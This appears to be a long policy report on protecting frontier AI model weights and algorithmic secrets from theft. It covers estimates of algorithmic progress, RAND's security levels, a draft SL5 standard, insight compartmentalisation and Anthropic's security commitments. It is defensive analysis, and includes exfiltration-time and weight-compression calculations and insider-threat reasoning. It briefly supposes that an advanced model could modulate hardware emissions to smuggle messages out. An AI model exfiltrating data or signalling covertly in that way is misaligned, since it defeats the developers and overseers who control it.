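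| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Value of six months' progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.6 times the compute |
| Running open models | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 2 times |
| All training, including later stages | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| Catching up with an existing model | 16 to 60 times | 4 to 7.7 times |

The last row does not measure the value of a secret, because a developer that is catching up can train on answers from the leader's model and knows that the goal is reachable. Fast catch-up weakens the case for secrecy. If the computing power needed falls 16-fold a year, a rival that starts six months later needs only a quarter of what the leader used.

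MIRI's estimate is also very unstable, ranging from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year for different levels of capability. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the method unreliable but agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catch-up progress. The commenter's own forecast for one level of performance implied a 13-fold saving over the following year.

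Part of the problem is that companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used. With so little data, a single pair of models can skew an estimate absurdly. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computing power. If that improvement were repeated every month for a year, the computing power needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against this kind of extrapolation.

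Another problem is that developers differ in skill. If those with the best algorithms also have the most computing power, an analyst may credit the computing power for gains that came from the algorithms, and so underestimate algorithmic progress. If they have less computing power than others, the analyst may overestimate it. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* warns that the error can be large, and Epoch AI's writer accepts that the true rate could be as little as a ninth of what one of his own papers found.

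The tenfold estimate also seems too high when applied over several years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the newer model should be about a million times more efficient. The two designs are not different enough to explain that. Epoch AI's writer suspects that better training data accounts for much of the difference. If he is right, some of the most valuable secrets are large, carefully prepared datasets, which nobody can pass on in conversation.

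### Does a thief with fewer chips gain less?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested whether an improvement helps a developer with little computing power as much as one with a lot. They trained small language models with and without various improvements and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same performance.

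Most of the improvements saved less than half the computing power. Their gains also overlapped, so together they reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. A state that steals a list of such improvements should also expect a smaller combined gain than that multiplication would give.

The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in order, grew from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the computing power used in 2023 and estimated an advantage of 352 times. Chinchilla scaling, a new rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more data, gave a further 3.7-fold gain.

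All algorithmic progress by 2023 gave an estimated 3,360-fold gain, and these two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. At the much smaller scale of 10¹⁶ operations, the estimated total gain was only about 20-fold.

Drawing a straight line between those two totals on logarithmic scales gives a rough estimate of what a thief would gain. A developer with a fifth of the 2023 computing power would have gained a factor of about 1,900, a little over half the leader's gain. One with a thousandth would have gained a factor of about 270. If the gains from new secrets depend on scale as the transformer's did, that dependence would be a modest handicap for China and a severe one for a small state.

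The evidence for this is thin. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 levels. They did not test data quality or anything invented after 2023.

Their result still weakens Aschenbrenner's case, because Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published Chinchilla scaling in 2022. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how one such change can look like a steady flow of new algorithms because it pays off more as computing power grows. If that happened, developers were making fewer discoveries than "threefold a year" suggests, and a spy would have had less to steal.

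A thief with few chips might still gain from stealing a record of the developer's experimental results. Some techniques look unremarkable in small tests but help in large ones, while others work in small tests but fail in large ones. Developers run expensive experiments to learn which techniques work at scale, and the stolen results would spare a rival much of that expense.

### How a secret gets out without a spy

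A rival can learn a technique without stealing it, by discovering it independently, hiring someone who knows it, reading about it in a paper or working it out from a product.

Independent discovery is likely when many teams read the same papers and face the same problems, but it is hard to prove because a company that found a technique by itself can look just like one that stole it. Hiring is easier to see. Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese laboratory could offer an American researcher $100 million. Under California law, employers mostly cannot stop staff from joining a competitor, so secrets can spread between companies, giving a foreign intelligence service more places to look for them.

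Developers also continue to publish research, although the leading American companies publish less. DeepSeek released technical reports on its V3 and R1 models, so a technique that an American company keeps secret may appear in a Chinese paper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders may also be able to infer part of a new architecture from a model's test results, answers and response speed.

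These routes add up. Suppose each has a constant chance per year, λ, of exposing the secret, independently of the others. The secret then lasts on average

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_3 + \lambda_4} \text{ years}$$

If each of the four routes alone would take a rival two years on average, the rival will learn the secret through one of them in six months on average. Adding a spy who would also need two years shortens this to 4.8 months, so stopping the spy would gain the developer only about five weeks. If each of the four routes would instead take ten years, the secret lasts an average of 30 months without the spy and 13 months with the spy. Protection against theft therefore gains the developer more time when the secret is hard to learn in other ways.

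Nobody has measured these rates. They may be lower for techniques that an armed force develops for its own classified systems, because the public can't use the product and the developers don't publish. Other states could still discover the same technique. Battlefield secrets are also harder to keep because the enemy sees the weapon in use.

### Reasoning models and mixtures of experts

The technique behind OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is a recent example of a valuable advance that spread quickly. Epoch AI estimated that it improved the early models' results on some science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

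In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q\*, which it later linked to OpenAI's work on reasoning models. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, without explaining in detail how it had trained them. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024 and released R1 in January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, though it had not fully caught up with closed models.

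DeepSeek caught up about four months after OpenAI's release, or about 14 months after the first report of the project. OpenAI had its advantage before the release, but for how long depends on when its researchers first got the method to work. Distillation may have helped DeepSeek, as the US government claims. But DeepSeek also published its own method, which rewarded the model for correct answers, so the speed at which it caught up does not prove that it stole OpenAI's method.

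The mixture-of-experts design spread more slowly. Google researchers had published a large language model of this type in 2017, but outsiders did not know whether a leading company had found the design worth using at full scale. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023 without disclosing its design. The press reported that summer that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Mistral released Mixtral, an open model with this design, in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release and 16 months after its training ended.

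Mixtral was weaker than GPT-4. The first open model to match GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024, and it was not a mixture of experts. Drawing on earlier studies, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that using a mixture of experts is worth about as much as doubling the computing power. Meta had enough chips to match GPT-4 without using one.

Reasoning was probably the more valuable of the two techniques, yet a rival reproduced it sooner after release than the other. This fits the view of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an insight's value has little to do with how easy it is to protect. But two cases are too few to establish how long a typical secret lasts, and they exclude any technique that no rival has noticed.

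### How far behind are Chinese and open models?

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from many tests. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier during that time was American.

Open models seem to be closer behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 29 May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI measurement put the gap at three months. Many leading open models are now Chinese, so the Chinese and open-model figures partly describe the same companies.

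The four-month figure depends on how the delay is measured. The average gap was eight index points, and Epoch AI says the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points would take almost seven months. The two figures probably differ because scores jump when companies release new models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that an analyst can measure the delay from the model scoring just above or just below the follower, or from a smooth trend.

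The choice of test matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests, which developers cannot easily train for, as on public ones. The private tests may overstate the gap somewhat, because testers often run open models through outside services that can make them perform worse.

A small difference in scores can also make the race look closer than it is. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a Stanford finding that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7 percent apart. That figure doesn't measure how long the Chinese developer would need to close the gap, or whether the models are equally good at military work.

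Hacking tests show a larger difference, as in the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 described earlier. Still, Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall on the browser-engine test, compared with 24 percent for the best previous open model. The score is imprecise because it came from only 41 tasks.

Open models have become much more useful for everyday work. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, but Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

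A short delay does not by itself show that secrets are leaking. Chinese developers could have closed the gap through distillation, published research, their own discoveries or the knowledge that something was possible. The delay between public releases can also be shorter than the delay between when the models finished training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, and a rival that releases its models sooner after training will look closer than it is.

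A long delay would not prove that secrecy works, either. By the calculation above, a fivefold disadvantage in computing power would leave China about seven months behind even with identical algorithms, which is the same as the average gap Epoch AI measured. The match may be a coincidence, because a country's share of chips is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run, but it shows that the gap can be explained without secrets.

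### Is computing power more important than design?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of computing power and technique. They used the training compute and test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much of each score came from computing power, from progress shared by the whole field, from the developer and from the individual model.

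One study attributes 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models to computing power. Over the period studied, progress shared by all developers had the same effect as a roughly 7.5-fold increase in computing power, while the computing power used for the top models grew almost 5,000-fold. The study concludes that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to computing power.

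In their results, ten times the compute raised the logarithm of a model's odds of a correct answer by 0.79. At that rate, a secret as useful as 1.7 times the compute would raise a model's score from 50 percent to about 55 percent, and one as useful as five times the compute would raise it to about 63 percent.

Technique can still matter between rivals despite the 80 to 90 percent figure, which mostly reflects the enormous growth in computing power over time. Two states competing in the same year may differ only fivefold in computing power. Mertens and colleagues found much larger differences in efficiency between developers, estimating that DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. These estimates include the effects of better data and of training on other models' answers, so they do not measure secret algorithms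 alone.

The method may also attribute to computing power some gains that came from design. If a technique helps only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues think the transformer did, part of its benefit will look like the benefit of scale. The data end in March 2025, so they include few reasoning models.

Technique mattered more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach one fairly low score fell 50-fold over the period, and the developers' own techniques contributed about as much to this fall as shared progress did. An armed force that has to fit a model onto a drone's cheap chip may therefore gain more from a stolen technique than one that wants the strongest possible model. This is an inference, because Mertens and colleagues studied language models and drones mostly use vision models.

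Efficiency also varied within a single company, where models near the top of the range used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom, after allowing for size and release date. Some of this gap comes from specialisation, but it suggests that even a developer with good techniques cannot apply them equally well every time. A thief would probably do worse because it would lack the skills that documents leave out.

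### Ding's argument about diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that inventing a technology first matters less than spreading its use. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied technologies that are useful in almost every industry, such as electricity and computers. He argues that these technologies gave an advantage to the countries that trained enough engineers to use them widely.

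Past competition between industrial powers suggests that a rival that stole the best AI design would gain little unless it had the people to use it across its economy and armed forces. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook other industrial powers partly because it spread machine tools and standardised parts through its factories. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips, but the United States adopted computers more widely, helped by a larger supply of software engineers.

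Ding and Allan Dafoe made a similar argument about armies in *Engines of Power*. They concluded from the history of electricity that such technologies have broad military effects that are slow to arrive, and favour armed forces with a strong civilian industry to draw on. The Pentagon's trouble deploying commercial models on its own systems, described earlier, fits this conclusion.

The argument is weaker for weapons that can be adopted without changing much else. A small team with a better hacking model could cause serious damage within weeks, and an army can put new software on drones it already has. Ding's evidence also covers decades, while Aschenbrenner expects AI to start improving itself so quickly that a lead of a few months could be decisive. In that case, keeping a design secret for even less than a year could matter a great deal.

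### What would settle the argument?

The length of the gap between American and Chinese models tells us little, because every side can explain it. Aschenbrenner predicted that the gap would widen unless secrets leaked, so he could take a short gap as evidence of leaks. Someone who believes in independent discovery could take it as evidence that secrecy is futile. More specific observations would be needed:

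| Observation | What it would support |
|---|---|
| A secretive developer stays more efficient for years than rivals with similar data and staff | Secrecy gives a lasting lead |
| Rivals with no access to a secret match its benefits within months, using different designs | Independent discovery soon erodes the lead |
| The gap follows the rival's supply of chips, while techniques change little | Computing power matters most |
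| Armies with equally good models differ greatly in how well they use them | Diffusion matters most |

A well-documented theft would also help answer the question. If a rival became much more efficient soon after stealing a technique, and its records showed that it used the technique, the theft would clearly have mattered. The Linwei Ding case doesn't provide this evidence, because nobody has shown that a leading Chinese model used what he took.

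The chip restrictions of autumn 2026 are a poor test of how much computing power matters, because they coincided with the tighter defences against distillation. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know how much computing power each new model used and where its training data came from, but the leading companies rarely publish either.

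## What security levels have been proposed for weights and designs?

To protect an AI model, a developer first has to decide which attackers to keep out, because defences that stop a criminal gang may barely slow an intelligence service, and measures that might stop an intelligence service make everyday research much harder. In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5, and matched each to one of its five grades of attacker. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed five levels for algorithmic insights, ISL1 to ISL5. Both teams designed their levels for companies, not armed forces.

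### Five levels for weights

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 has also taken the measures in SL1 and SL2. The table lists the attacker grades described earlier alongside the main measures each level adds.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | What the developer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited training, several days, up to $1,000 | Standard cloud security, two-step login, access logs, regular updates |
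| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
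| SL4 | OC4: standard state operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state support | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four layers |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, state infrastructure built over decades | A network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone with access, mathematically verified hardware, eight layers |

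A developer can reach SL1 largely by using a modern cloud provider and ordinary security products. To reach SL2, it must apply good industry practice everywhere and keep the weights on a limited number of servers. RAND warns that SL2 does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a developer at that level.

SL3 covers insiders. Staff work with the weights through a program that offers a few simple functions, such as running the model, and makes copying the file difficult. The developer must also assume that an attacker already has some unexpected advantage, such as an employee's account or a zero-day.

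At SL4 the developer builds its most important defences into hardware instead of relying on software, because a state may hold many zero-days. One of these defences is confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next big step in protecting weights, although it was not ready for full-scale use in mid-2024. RAND also wants the developer to test employees' integrity occasionally and to vet its investors.

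RAND words its top level more cautiously than the others. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority ones. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

### How RAND chose the measures

RAND started from the experts' feasibility ratings described earlier and assigned the defences against each attack route to the lowest security level whose attackers could use that route. Eight routes were probably out of reach for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for those at OC4 or OC5, so only the top two levels need defences against them. RAND then revised the lists over several rounds with the experts, partly because some defences back up others.

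The layers of defence in the table are an example of such backup. If each layer fails with probability *q*, and the failures are independent, all *n* layers fail together with probability

$$q^n$$

If each layer of security independently has a 30 percent chance of failing, an attacker gets through two layers 9 percent of the time, four layers 0.8 percent of the time and eight layers less than 0.01 percent of the time. Real layers are less independent. An administrator with rights over three of them could switch off all three, and so could an attacker who found a flaw in a chip that all three share.

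RAND also points out that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, a developer with excellent software defences may still have an employee who takes bribes.

### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, is turning RAND's top level, SL5, into detailed requirements with the help of AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is the first draft, version 0.1. The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The project's web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* (Institute for Security and Technology), gives three to six months for putting it into effect.

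The draft focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Its main use case is a company close to automating AI research. Such a company would earn more from its models' internal research than from selling access to them, so it would lose less by cutting them off from the internet.

The company would develop, train and run its protected models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network may span several sites joined by encrypted links. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

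This network contains weight enclaves, smaller networks that hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Computers in an enclave run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. If anyone alters the code, the signature no longer matches, so the computer can block it. Researchers may not write and try out code interactively in an enclave. If a model writes its own experiments, they run outside the enclave on machines with limited privileges.

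Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave, so larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. This could make it impossible to train one model at several sites, because the machines normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could instead exchange updates by disk once a day.

### What a slow connection stops

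The draft does not set a figure for the bandwidth limit, so take one megabit a second as an example. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. If *M* bits have to leave over a link that carries *B* bits a second, the shortest possible time is

$$T = \frac{M}{B} = \frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^6} = 8 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 93 \text{ days}$$

The limit holds even if nobody notices the thief, because the hardware cannot send data any faster. The thief would also need the entire link to finish in 93 days, leaving no room for legitimate traffic. Hiding the weights in 1 percent of the traffic would take about 25 years. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 with little loss of accuracy. If the same were possible for a model with a trillion weights, a thief using the full link could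 steal it in about 13 days instead of 93.

The developer can lower the limit only so far, because the model's answers have to leave too. A 750-word answer takes up about 4,000 bytes, so a one-megabit link can carry about 31 answers a second, which is plenty for a research team or an intelligence unit. But a million soldiers and officials who each sent 20 requests a day, as in the earlier example, would need nearly 700 answers a second at the busiest hour. The link would have to be about 22 times as fast, and a thief with full use of it could remove the terabyte in about four days.

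A developer can reduce the traffic by removing the model's written-out reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or by summarising results inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs it has to send, and they call for other controls where it isn't.

### Buildings, chips and people

The draft's building requirements draw on the rules for rooms where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell with soundproofing and radio shielding. Wireless devices are forbidden, as are windows unless safety codes require them. Staff enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which prevents anyone from following them in.

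The racks that process the weights need their own shielding to protect against side channels. It weakens radio emissions by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model could deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out of the building.

The chip requirements assume that an attacker may already control the server. The AI chip would therefore have to protect the weights itself:

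- keep its own secret keys where the server cannot read them
- decrypt the weights only inside the chip and block the server from that memory
- encrypt everything it sends to neighbouring chips
- refuse to run unsigned code
- detect physical tampering, and possibly erase its data in response

Existing chips do not meet all these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for some protection, and commercial chip-makers do not claim to protect against physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data. Chip-makers need years to add security features, so AI companies have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed.

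The draft sorts employees into five sensitivity grades. Everyone fills in a form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and for the top two grades the company also interviews the applicant and referees. The company repeats the checks every 18 months for the lowest grade and every 13 months for the highest. Only people with the highest grade may enter a protected area without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

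Two people must also approve critical operations on the weights, and at least one of them must hold the highest grade. If one employee in 200 were a spy, two employees chosen at random would both be spies about once in 40,000 times. But a state that can place one agent may be able to place two, and could try to get them onto the same shift.

### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues single out three questions that could change the design:

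- Can a company vet its staff well enough without the government's information and legal powers?
- Can anyone reliably detect training data or other incoming material that an attacker has doctored?
- Can long-distance links withstand a capable state, even with several encryption devices in a row?

Many details also remain unsettled. These include the bandwidth limit, how much shielding the racks need, whether suitable chips will be available in time, and whether a company can closely monitor its staff in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

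The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the present course, developers will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. Reaching it after that would be too late for the draft's main use case.

### Five levels for insights

Each insight level builds on the weight level with the same number and should stop the same grade of attacker. A developer can still choose different levels for each, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. The table shows how the developer divides up knowledge at each level and what other measures it adds.

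| Level | How the developer divides up knowledge | Other additions |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal division | Intrusion detection, private copies of models for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Encrypted devices, security training, procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Named compartments, each with a list of authorised people | Labels on documents, a ban on personal devices and USB sticks, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
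| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment | Shielded rooms, two-person access, rules on foreign travel, social media and remote work |
| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments | Government-style clearances, a ban on remote work, possibly housing on site |

A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but it cannot confine insights that also exist in chat messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore organise their security levels around compartmentalisation, which means limiting what each person and device holds.

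Suppose 300 researchers each know all ten of a company's secrets. A spy who recruits any one of them gets all ten. If each researcher knows only one secret, the spy has to recruit at least ten people to get all ten secrets, and has 30 possible sources for each secret instead of 300.

The drawback is that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas, and at ISL5 nobody could legitimately combine two of the most sensitive ones. Managers would have to plan the work so that researchers seldom needed to, which is difficult because researchers don't always know in advance which ideas will turn out to be related.

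Protecting insights also disrupts daily work more than protecting weights does. An engineer can use a model without being able to copy its file, but a researcher has to know an idea to work on it. Researchers still have that knowledge at home, at conferences and on holiday, so the restrictions have to apply there too. At ISL4, staff report certain relationships to the company and get approval before they publish. Holidays are compulsory, because a colleague covering for an absent employee may discover something that employee is hiding. The company may also plant false information so that it can trace a leak by what gets out.

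The experts behind the insight levels disagreed about the physical measures. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and radio shielding were worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. The intelligence specialists may know of attacks that their colleagues have never seen, but they may also be used to workplaces where security takes priority over speed. Supporters of strict measures generally accepted that they were expensive and reduced productivity, and critics generally accepted that they would be needed to stop a state. The two sides disagreed about whether a given company's insights were valuable enough to justify the measures.

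### Can a system in use withstand a top-priority operation?

RAND's experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Past breaches support the more pessimistic view, since RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered serious breaches despite investing heavily in security.

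The experts also disagreed about two measures that matter most when a model is in heavy use. Some insisted that weights could be secure only if no more than a few dozen people had access, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. Some thought limits on outgoing data were extremely useful and cost little, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly hamper legitimate use. The bandwidth calculation suggests that both views of data limits could be right for different systems, because a limit that gives a small research team enough capacity would severely restrict a public service.

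A model in use is harder to protect than one in storage. RAND's SL5 keeps weights on a fully isolated network except when they are in production use, and RAND said that developers needed more research before they could serve customers at that level. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led the RAND study, also concludes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against a capable state's top-priority operations. Nevo wants the US government to build small pilot facilities that run models without training them from scratch, followed by full-scale ones costing tens of billions of dollars.

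The SL5 draft avoids part of this problem by not serving outside customers. That would suit a classified military network better than a public service, because armed forces already keep outsiders off such networks. But data, software and replacement chips still have to enter the network, and a rival state could tamper with any of them. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening of incoming data cannot stop sophisticated attackers.

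A system can also meet its level and still fall to repeated attempts. RAND's feasibility ratings concern a single operation, and SL4 should stop "most" standard state operations, not all of them. Suppose an SL4 system has a 90 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one of five independent operations succeeds is then

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

A state that really wants the weights can keep trying, and may learn from each failure.

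The pessimists have a strong case that SL5 would not keep weights safe indefinitely, but it could still be worth having. If strong defences delayed a theft by a year, the stolen model might be no better than what the rival could download by then.

### Do the levels measure protection or only prescribe it?

RAND defined each level by the attacker it should stop, then listed the measures it thought a developer would need at a minimum. A developer could complete the list and still fail to stop that attacker, or could stop it by other means. RAND says its lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and admits that a prescriptive approach can distract an organisation from its own needs. It accepted that risk because developers who define security for themselves can disagree widely about how much is enough.

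Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their insight levels descriptive because the levels set out what it would probably take to protect an insight from a given attacker, and leave the developer to decide whether the insight deserves that protection. In practice, a developer that has chosen which attacker to defend against still ends up with a list of measures, which settles what to protect but not whether the protection works.

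Both scales rest on expert judgement. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belonged in a level than about which ones contributed most to security, so a developer with a limited budget gets little guidance on where to start. For the insight levels, the researchers calculated "gap scores", which compared the experts' ratings of attackers' abilities with their ratings of the defences. A large gap could show that a level was too weak or too strong according to those ratings, but not whether the ratings were accurate.

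RAND thinks its assessments may understate the threat. National security specialists told its researchers that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and attackers may have methods that no expert has thought of. RAND also expects its advice on AI-specific defences to change quickly. It assumed that the thief was a foreign state working in secret, and a company whose own government might raid it would be much harder to protect.

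Realistic attacks would be better evidence than opinions. Nevo wants the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, break-ins and deception. One success would expose a real weakness. A run of failures would be less conclusive. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that 12 independent attacks over three years all fail is

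$$(1-p)^{12}$$

This equals 5 percent when *p* is 0.22, so even three years without a breach would be compatible with a 22 percent chance of success per attack. The SL5 draft currently sets a weaker requirement for its buildings, since a company's own security chief could certify them. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions.

### Weights that leave the building

An armed force can apply much of this to a frontier model in a guarded data centre. RAND's study also covers models that another organisation runs on its own premises, which is the closest match to a classified network. But RAND assumed that the weights were very large and that users accessed them online, and neither is true of a drone's model.

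A 100-megabyte drone model would take about 13 minutes to send over the one-megabit link, and an enemy that has captured the drone doesn't need a link. Guards and two-person rules don't protect the drone once it takes off. The chip requirements in the SL5 draft are more useful here because they overlap with the anti-tamper measures described earlier, but they would raise the same cost problem on a cheap drone.

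The armed force can much better protect what stays at the base, including the training data, the training recipe and any larger model from which it derived the drone's model. On RAND's scale, the force might aim for SL4 at the base and accept that the weights aboard the drone will have no comparable protection once the drone crosses the front line.

It is harder to decide where to keep the weights of a frontier model used by a headquarters near the front. The force could leave the weights at home and let the headquarters query the model over a radio or satellite link. At 10 kilobits a second, a 750-word answer would take about three seconds to send, so even a poor connection would do for text, but the enemy could jam it. If the force moved a server to the headquarters instead, the staff could still use the model when the link failed, but an enemy that overran the position could carry off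 a terabyte of weights.

Even RAND's highest attacker category mainly describes espionage, but an army advancing on a headquarters may bring far more people than any spying operation. Unless the server lost its encryption keys when the power went off, the staff would need a quick way to destroy the weights, and would have to use it before they were certain the position was lost.

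## How well are weights and designs protected now?

Frontier AI companies probably cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their weights. Outsiders cannot measure the protection directly, because companies keep the details secret to avoid helping attackers. The public evidence consists of company statements, a few informal estimates and a study of what common security standards leave out. The public knows even less about military networks, though Congress has told the Pentagon to set security rules for the AI it buys.

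### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic is a useful example of what a frontier developer promises because it publishes its security goals and reports on its progress. It protects its most capable models under ASL-3, a standard from its own scale that is not the same as RAND's SL3. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic said it would check whether the weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers". That test did not cover foreign intelligence services, although Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names well-resourced states among those who target weights.

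The standard also excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has compromised, following a revision in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The policy defined sophisticated insiders as people who had standing access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. Those are the people best placed to steal the weights, and RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop them.

The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the exclusion. A main purpose of ASL-3 is to keep people from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thinks large numbers of people are more likely to get an unrestricted model through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft, and that the few employees who could steal the weights add little to the risk. This argument is reasonable for terrorism but not for a rival state, because a state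 needs only one person to steal the weights for it.

In October 2024 Anthropic described the controls it planned for ASL-3, many of which it already had. Researchers would use tools that gave them no direct access to the weights. Anyone who needed direct access would get it temporarily, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. The company also planned to search its premises for listening devices and to plant fake weights that would set off an alarm if an intruder opened them.

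Anthropic's current policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
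| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | At least ASL-3 | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Experimental projects on extreme security, and AI analysis of detailed logs | Roughly SL4, plus controls on every insider up to the chief executive |

Anthropic says it cannot commit to the last column on its own, because if careful developers paused to improve their protections, the least careful would set the pace. It does promise to delay its work if it has, or will soon have, a model in the bottom row and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. How well it protects its most valuable models may therefore depend on how close its competitors are.

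Even the recommendations for all developers may be too weak. Anthropic wants models that can automate AI research to be protected against thieves backed by the most capable states, and it expects SL4 to be roughly enough. But SL4 is not meant to stop an operation that a state treats as a top priority, and such a model would be an obvious target for one.

### Anthropic's goals for 2027

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centres to this goal because it is building its own. Anthropic also says in the roadmap that AI could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, in fields that include weapons development, as soon as early 2027. It could therefore have a model this capable months before it finishes the improvements.

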